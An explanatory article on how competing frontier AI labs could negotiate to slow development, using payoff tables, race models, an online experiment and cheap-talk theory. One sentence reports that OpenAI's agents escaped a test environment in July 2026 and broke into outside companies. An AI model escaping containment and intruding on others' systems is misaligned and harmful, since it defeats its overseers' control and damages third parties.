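# Negotiation between frontier AI labs: agreements, incentives and beliefs about rivals

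## Why competing AI labs would negotiate at all

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Five are American-owned: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. These companies compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, but leaders of several have said publicly that AI development should go more slowly than competition allows. Negotiation between labs includes any exchange in which one lab tries to influence how fast or how carefully another works, from a social media post to a signed contract.

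The case for negotiating starts from the difficulty of slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI capabilities. As Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time, but they worry about what the others would do meanwhile. Experts cited by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* likewise said that a lab that slows alone risks ceding ground to less cautious rivals.

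### What a lead is worth

Customers who pay for the strongest model can switch suppliers when another lab releases a better one, and investors watch the same releases. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) described as the largest public offering in history. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause in training and evaluating most of its capable models hurt it competitively. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice, and the article gives no figure for the harm.

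The money pays for large workforces. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter by thezvi, reproduces LinkedIn counts from July 2026 that put OpenAI at 10,473 employees, Google DeepMind at 10,219 and Anthropic at 5,567. Skilled researchers can choose among these employers, so a lab that falls behind risks losing them, though this effect is harder to measure than a share sale.

Labs near the front also get a hearing with governments. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the first company head to speak at a lunch with heads of state at the G7 summit in June 2026 (*AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to a meeting on rules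 for frontier models, and that smaller labs were discontented.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the regulators proposed by the heads of three labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that can block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, and Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum that certifies countries and companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they bind. Quoted in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The objection also applies to negotiation between labs, since a safety agreement can keep smaller competitors out.

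Being in front has a disadvantage, because the leading lab draws more government attention than one just behind it. Anthropic had to suspend two of its strongest models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported.

### How close the labs are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives each developer's highest score among models released up to 2 August 2026. The last column gives Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that score.

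| Developer | Best-scoring model | Released | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |
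| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores differ by less than one point, and their ranges overlap almost entirely, so the index does not show which of the two was ahead. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is about three weeks of progress, and the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot is a little over four months.

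The top-ranked AI model changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. However, that count includes cases where a lab replaced its own best model. Of the 17 record-setting models in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released 12, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two, and the leading company changed only nine times. OpenAI held first place for three spells of about six to seven months each, while Google DeepMind's two spells lasted 16 and 23 days.

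Globaia, a website that presents Epoch AI's data, later counted 12 times that the record passed from one lab to another. That would mean three more changes since June 2026, but the count is approximate at best, because the site lists GPT-4's score as 122 and Epoch AI's own table lists it as 126.

For a lab considering slowing down, the company count matters more than the model count. Google DeepMind would have lost either of its leads if it had delayed by six weeks, whereas OpenAI could have delayed that long early in any of its long spells and stayed ahead. OpenAI could not have known this at the time, because a lab cannot see how close its rivals' unreleased models are.

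Two or three American labs that agreed to hold back would also have to consider developers outside the agreement, which may gain ground while it lasts. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and by four months at the narrowest point. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

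### Some ideas from game theory

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, suppose two bakers on the same street, Anna and Ben, must each decide whether to open on Sundays. Their customers buy the same amount of bread each week either way. If both shops open or both stay closed, each baker keeps the usual customers, but staying closed also gives them a free day. If only one opens, that baker wins customers from the other.

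A *payoff* is the total value of a result to a player, here the takings plus the value of the free day. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Suppose both bakers care more about customers than about having Sundays off. Anna does better by opening whether or not Ben does, because she wins some of his customers if he closes and avoids losing some of hers if he opens. The same is true for Ben. The only equilibrium is for both shops to open, although both bakers would prefer both closed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to close does not help by itself, since each baker gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

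Now suppose each baker values a free Sunday more than the customers gained by opening when the other is closed, but less than the customers lost by closing when the other is open. Anna now does best to close if her rival closes, and still does best to open if her rival opens. There are two equilibria, one in which both shops close and one in which both open, and both bakers prefer the first. This is an *assurance game*. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Both may work every Sunday, even though they would rather close, because neither trusts the other to stay closed.

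Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' situation as the first of these games. The employees' phrase about pressure not to slow unilaterally fits both games, because a lab that holds back alone loses in either one. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals would be careful, and the labs' conduct is better evidence of this than their complaints about pressure.

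A *commitment* is a step that removes one of a player's own options or makes it much less attractive to that player. If Anna rents her oven to a school kitchen every Sunday, she can no longer open that day. In the assurance game, Ben closes too once he hears of it, because closing is his best reply to a closed shop. In the prisoner's dilemma, he opens and takes her customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides its proposals along a similar line. Anthropic commits on its own to admit outside evaluators, while limits on the rate of progress wait for a later step that requires the whole industry to coordinate. If rivals do not follow, admitting evaluators slows a lab only a little, but limiting its progress could slow it a great deal.

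Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each baker privately tells the miller that they want to close, and the miller passes Ben's message to Anna. She now knows what Ben wants, but not whether he received her message. If he didn't, he may open as a precaution, which gives her a reason to open too. A short face-to-face conversation would remove the doubt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the employee letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. The signatories agree on less than the number of signatures suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory at Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers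 a plan to a panicked response.

### Three kinds of dealing

Labs deal with one another through public statements, private talks and written agreements. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman agreed within hours, according to Axios. Public statements like these are the quickest way to create common knowledge, because they reach every rival at once and each rival can see that the others have heard them. They are also cheap talk, meaning that a lab can make them just as easily whether or not they are true. Legislators, investors and the labs' own staff also hear them, and a lab may be speaking mainly to those audiences.

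Private talks let labs discuss details they would not share publicly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, people familiar with the matter told The Information in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. People who described the talks to CNN traced them to an essay Hassabis published in July, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on the record on 15 September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the company holds that each firm should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic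 May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Putting an agreement in writing fixes its terms, so the parties can later tell whether someone has broken it. In March 2025, all member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in models and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The forum spent about a year with the firms' experts and lawyers defining what the agreement would cover. A year after signing, members had exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum is reporting on its own work, but the exchange shows that fierce competitors can write down terms and act on them when the subject is narrow. The agreement, as described, does not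 limit how fast members may build.

### What an agreement can change

An agreement can change what a lab gains by moving fast. For example, two bakers could sign a contract under which anyone who opens on a Sunday pays the other a fine larger than the extra takings. Each baker would then do better to stay closed if the other does, so they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. Labs have few private ways to fine one another, which is one reason their leaders turn to governments. Amodei wants the state to have the power to block training or releases, and OpenAI has called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing do not lose out to faster ones.

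Negotiation can also change what a lab believes its rivals will do. If Ben lets Anna's apprentice walk past his shop on Sundays and look at the shutters, Anna's payoffs stay the same, but she no longer has to guess whether he is open. Amodei's embedded evaluators, independent assessors with nearly the same access to a lab as an employee, would similarly reduce guesswork between labs, provided that rivals trust the evaluators and learn what they find.

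The least obvious change is in a lab's second-order beliefs, meaning what it believes its rivals think of it. Suppose a lab intends to be careful and has good reason to think that its main rival would like to be careful too. It may still suspect that the rival thinks the lab's promises are insincere. It then expects the rival to go fast in self-defence, so it goes fast itself. The lab already understands the rival's intentions, so more information about them would not solve the problem. It needs evidence that the rival understands the lab's intentions, such as a reply in which the rival acts on them.

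Whether labs need better information or different payoffs depends on the game they are in. In an assurance game, better information can be enough to bring both labs to the outcome they both prefer. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by going fast, so only a change in the payoffs will stop it. A lab that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma wastes effort on penalties it doesn't need. The opposite mistake is usually worse, because the lab slows down trusting a promise that its rival gains by breaking.

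## Working out what kind of race the labs are in

### A payoff table for two labs

A lab can work out which game it is in by comparing four outcomes. Suppose labs A and B each choose between *careful*, accepting delay for the sake of safety, and *fast*, putting speed first. The table gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters more than their size.

| | B careful | B fast |
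|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a lab that goes fast alone loses part of its gain, either because its rushed model causes an accident that drives customers away or because a regulator fines it. Its payoff in the table might then fall from 4 to 2.

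| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by being careful if B is careful, but still does best by going fast if B is fast. This is an assurance game, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3p to A on average, because A gets 3 if B is careful and nothing if B is fast. Going fast is worth 2p + (1 − p). Being careful is therefore better when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), or when p is above the belief threshold of 1/2.

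The threshold depends on how much a lab loses by being wrong in each direction. Let a be the loss from misplaced trust (being careful when the rival is fast) and b the loss from misplaced suspicion (going fast when the rival is careful). The threshold is a/(a + b), which is one half in the second table, where both losses are 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, b is −1 because going fast against a careful rival brings a gain, so being careful isn't worthwhile however confident a lab is that its rival will be careful.

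In the second table, the penalty of 2 applies only to a lab that goes fast alone. If it applied to every fast lab, the payoff when both go fast would fall from 1 to −1. Being careful would then be best whatever the rival did, so neither lab would need to trust the other.

A lab also has to consider its rivals' payoffs. If A has the payoffs in the second table but B would still gain 4 by going fast alone, B goes fast, and A, if it knows this, goes fast too. With more rivals, A needs more confidence in each one. Suppose A has four rivals and a single fast one is enough to spoil the benefit of being careful. Being careful is then A's better choice only if it thinks the probability that all four will be careful is above one half. If A thinks they decide independently and are equally likely to be careful, it must give each of them a probability of more than 84%.

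### A model of a race to be first

The payoff table treats care as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose how careful to be. In its model, n teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect that risk.

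µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, a more skilled rival can easily overcome that advantage. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team with full precautions.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), promises low enmity in this sense. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting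 it, but the quoted passage does not specify who decides whether a rival qualifies.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how safe the teams will be in equilibrium under three assumptions about what they know.

*No team knows any capability, including its own.* If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(ne), or at full safety if that is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

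*Each team knows only its own capability.* A team with capability x chooses safety s = x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. In the same two-team case, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

*Every team knows every team's capability.* Only the gap in capability between the two strongest teams now matters. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than this gap. The extra risk is not worth it for the runner-up if the leader's safety is no higher than the gap divided by e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the gap averages one third, and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

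The table applies the formulas to some other cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Disaster if teams know nothing | Disaster if each knows its own capability | Disaster if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher µ lowers the danger in every setting, and so does lower enmity. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability or everybody's. When each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough. With enmity e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and a weak team rarely beats four others.

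The model also shows how a race can get worse by small steps. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 that know nothing about capabilities. If both choose full safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.5 while its rival stays at 1, its expected payoff falls to about 0.44, but if it cuts only to 0.8, its payoff rises to about 0.54. The rival then has a reason to cut too, and the teams keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. If the only choices were full safety and half safety, this would be an assurance game with a belief threshold of two thirds. Because teams can also make smaller cuts, they end up at half safety anyway. Similarly, a lab might not want to skip its safety tests while its rivals run theirs, but still be tempted to shorten them by a week.

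### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The race is safest in this model when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When µ is at least ne, teams without this information already take full precautions. Learning more cannot make them any safer, and some may take fewer precautions if they find out that a rival is close behind or that their own chances are poor.

What teams know also determines which situations are dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut their precautions, so the winner takes risks only when every team is weak. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so the danger shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ when capabilities are private but only in proportion to 1/µ when they are public.

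Races where both enmity and µ are low are an exception, as in the third row of the table. A team that knows only its own capability has to guard against a close rival that may not exist. It would act more safely if it could see that it was well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in such races and to keep it secret where enmity or µ is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

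Frontier labs are somewhere between these settings. They can compare released models but not unreleased ones. If the theoretical model applied directly, publishing more precise comparisons between two labs as closely matched as Anthropic and OpenAI would tend to make both labs less careful.

The three settings differ only in what teams know about capability. In each of them, a team can work out its rivals' safety policy from the equilibrium, which real labs cannot do. The comparison is therefore not an argument against letting rivals see a lab's precautions. An evaluator could confirm to rivals that a lab had completed its safety tests without revealing how well its unreleased model performed. This could raise p, the probability that the lab is careful, without telling rivals how close they are.

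### Five conditions for cooperation

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has a finish line and one winner. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead of the others. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They use "cooperate" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safe development, so companies can cooperate and still compete on everything else.

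Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party believes it gains by not cooperating. An older definition required that each party gain by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". They replaced this phrase with "given what we expect others will do". Their definition covers the assurance game as well as the prisoner's dilemma, so a lab that agrees it faces a collective action problem still has to find out which of the two games it is in.

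They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The table lists each as a question a lab can ask about its own position. The last column shows the effect of changing one payoff in the assurance game with a threshold of one half.

| Condition | Question for the lab | Effect on the belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | How likely are our rivals to be careful, and how likely do they think we are? | Threshold stays at 1/2, but p rises |
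| Shared upside | What would we gain if every lab were careful? | Raising the 3 to 4 lowers it to 1/3 |
| Low exposure | If we are careful and a rival is not, how much do we lose, and can we recover? | Raising the 0 to 0.5 lowers it to 1/3 |
| Low advantage | If our rivals are careful and we are not, how much do we gain, and for how long? | Lowering the 2 to 1 lowers it to 1/3 |
| Shared downside | How badly does it end for us if everyone goes fast? | Lowering the 1 to 0.5 lowers it to 1/3 |

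It is not obvious whether being first to market is an advantage. The first company can gain customers who find it inconvenient to leave, and can secure scarce chips and researchers. But later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite studies that found entering late is often better. They present their own analysis as a pessimistic case, which assumes that being first brings at least a moderate benefit.

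The top place on Epoch AI's index changes often, so a lab that goes fast while others are careful may not keep its gain for long. This suggests low advantage. But a careful lab can lose its place just as quickly, which suggests high exposure. A lab has to consider both to judge its position correctly.

The question about the shared downside is also harder for a company than for society as a whole. Drug companies also compete to reach the market quickly, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies pay for less of it, because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the system, and no company can pay out more than it owns. A disaster that would cost far more than a company's assets therefore matters less to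 the company than it would to a government.

### A laboratory race

Other researchers have modelled technology races. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) analysed when to regulate an idealised AI race, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied uncertainty and information in races between countries. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, experimentally studied how people behave in an idealised AI race.

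They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both simultaneously chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round. If the rival chose Safe, a company earned 2.4 units for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the amounts were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

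The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winning or tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The type of game depends on the maximum risk. The next table gives a player's expected earnings if each player sticks to one choice throughout. The belief thresholds follow from those earnings.

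| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | None |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.03 |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate how the type of game depends on the maximum risk. Below about 13%, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Between about 13% and 51%, both players would do better if both chose Safe, but each gains by choosing Unsafe, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 52% and 92%, the game is an assurance game, and above that Safe is best whatever the rival does.

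A rule enforcing Safe play would therefore help the players in the prisoner's dilemma range, where better information about each other would not be enough. Below 13%, such a rule would cost them money, but it could still be justified if their accidents hurt other people, a harm the game leaves out.

If players can vary their choices from round to round, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. A player who chooses Unsafe once and then matches a Safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single choice carries a 10% chance of a setback. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small cut in safety can benefit a player when a large one does not.

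From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered a test of whether participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and found practically no difference (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread, was 0.03). The 10% group differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount (0.34 and 0.32). Participants' willingness to take risks, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

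The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis they had registered in advance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. This result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step of lead slightly raised the estimated odds of an Unsafe choice.

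Most choices were Unsafe even at a maximum risk of 90%, where two players who stayed Safe would expect 59 units each and two who stayed Unsafe about 7. People can therefore fail to reach the better result even when they need very little trust in each other to justify trying for it. This is a useful warning for labs, but participants decided alone and could earn at most £5 on top of their fee. Labs' decisions involve executives, safety staff, lawyers and investors, who may restrain one another or add to the pressure. Players also couldn't negotiate, and falling behind protected them from a setback, whereas a lab that loses a race isn't protected from a disaster that the winner causes.

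### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

When Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, it compared only slowing down together with slowing down alone. In the payoff table, this means 3 is better than 1 and 0 is bad, which is true of both games.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in the racers' own interest. They mainly discuss countries, especially the United States and China. They start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the view they oppose, then change its payoffs one at a time. Like the payoffs used here, theirs are meant to show only how the outcomes rank.

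| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Not racing while the rival races | Both race | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | None |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The second row is the same as the first payoff table in this section, so greater danger by itself does not end the prisoner's dilemma if it lowers only the payoff when both race. The third row reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that a winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because rivals can steal its models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. But the belief threshold is 1, so restraint is never strictly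 better than racing, and is equally good only if a lab is certain that its rival will hold back.

The last step turns the situation into an assurance game, and it is the easiest to dispute. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks and might ease military tension. Some of those benefits would come from agreements, inspections and sanctions that do not yet exist, and the paper does not estimate how likely they are. A critic could accept everything up to the third row and still expect a race.

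The paper also takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It treats such certainty as unrealistic, partly because a country's own conduct affects its rival's. If one side races, the other may conclude that it must race too, so a country that mistakenly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma can cause the race it expects.

Parts of this argument apply well to companies. The lead changes hands often, and rivals learn from one another's products, so a lab that goes fast alone may gain less than the payoff of 4 in the first table. Labs can also share the cost of designing safety tests, which increases the value of being careful together.

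Other parts apply less well. A government has reason to treat a catastrophe among its citizens as harm to itself. A company bears only some of that harm, so the same danger deters it less. Falling behind may also be worse for a company, because a country that comes second still exists, whereas a lab that loses its investors may not. This makes misplaced trust more harmful and so raises the belief threshold. Racing could be profitable for the labs even if it is against the interest of the countries where they are based.

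### Evidence that would tell the games apart

A lab that expects its rivals to go fast will go fast in either game, so its current speed does not show which game it is in. A lab's statement that it would slow down if others did is weak evidence too, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits if its rivals believe this and slow down.

The best evidence is what a lab does when it has good reason to think its main rivals are being careful. Suppose two labs delay their next models to complete safety tests, and outside evaluators confirm the delay. A third lab would keep going or bring its own release forward if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it would slow down too, provided the news raised its confidence above its belief threshold. A lab that kept going might still be in an assurance game but worried about a fourth lab, so researchers would have to check which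 rivals it was watching.

Commercial data could help to estimate the payoffs. A figure for the competitive harm that OpenAI attributed to its September pause would show how exposed a careful lab is, but telling the two games apart would require data on what its rivals gained. If customers moved to other labs and stayed there after OpenAI resumed work, a lab has much more to gain from going fast against a careful rival than if most of them soon came back.

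Accidents can lower the payoff for going fast alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, Sam Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its own training. If going fast alone brings a one-in-five chance of an accident that lowers a lab's payoff by 10 units, the expected loss is 2, which reduces the payoff from 4 to 2. Labs have better information than anyone else about how likely an accident is and how much they would lose, including unpublished records of near misses.

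Internal plans would be better evidence than public statements of what kind of race the labs are in. Before a release, a lab may forecast its revenue on the assumption that competitors delay their own models. If managers go ahead because the forecast shows a large and lasting gain, the lab is behaving as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. If they use a competitor's delay to extend their own testing, the lab is behaving as if it were in an assurance game. But they might also extend testing because they fear that competitors would retaliate later, and that fear can restrain a lab even when it would gain from a single fast move.

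The kind of race may differ between decisions within the same lab. Releasing a model with no safety testing could hurt a company more than it helps, even if all its rivals are careful, but cutting the last few days of testing could look profitable every time, particularly if nobody outside the lab would notice.

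## Showing and reading intentions

### What rivals can learn from talk

A lab in an assurance game has to judge how likely its rival is to be careful. Much of its evidence is cheap talk, such as a speech or an essay in favour of slowing down. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements carry information. In one example, a company must decide whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company learns nothing.

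A lab talking to a rival is usually in the same position as Sally when she wants the better-paid job. It benefits from being trusted whether it intends to be careful or to go fast, so it will promise care either way. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this can happen even in an assurance game. In the version used here, a lab that has already decided to go fast gets a payoff of 2 if its rival is careful and only 1 if its rival is fast, so it has a reason to promise care that it doesn't intend to take.

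A lab can learn something from what a rival says if their interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker can then credibly give only a rough report, which can be more precise the closer the two sides' preferences are. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous the next generation of models will be, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Its rival wants to slow down by an amount equal to the danger, but the lab wants it to slow down a little more. In the standard version of the model, each side's loss is the square of the difference between the slowdown it wants and the one it gets. If the lab wants 0.1 more slowdown than its rival does, it can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it wants 0.25 more, nothing it says is credible. A lab therefore needs evidence before it can believe a precise warning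 from a competitor, though a vague warning may be honest.

Ignoring cheap talk completely is always consistent with rational behaviour. Farrell and Rabin think listeners rarely do this when they share a language with the speaker. Listeners instead start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

Part of the answer may be that the speaker is addressing someone else. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. Staff and legislators may reward a lab for cautious words whatever it does, which makes those words less informative to rivals. Investors can make a lab's words more informative. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 listed a delay of more than a month in training a new model among the risks to investors, according to Tech Trenches'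 *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. Its author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies statements like this, which a speaker can falsify but faces a penalty for falsifying.

### A worked update

Suppose lab A has a belief threshold of 0.5 and puts the probability that lab B is careful at 0.4. A then sees B either make a statement in favour of safety or carry out a costly pause. The table shows how A should revise its probability in each case, using illustrative figures for how often each kind of lab would do these things.

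| What A sees | Careful labs that would do this | Fast labs that would do this | A's new probability that B is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | 95% | 85% | 0.43 |
| No statement | 5% | 15% | 0.18 |
| A costly pause | 80% | 30% | 0.64 |
| No pause | 20% | 70% | 0.16 |

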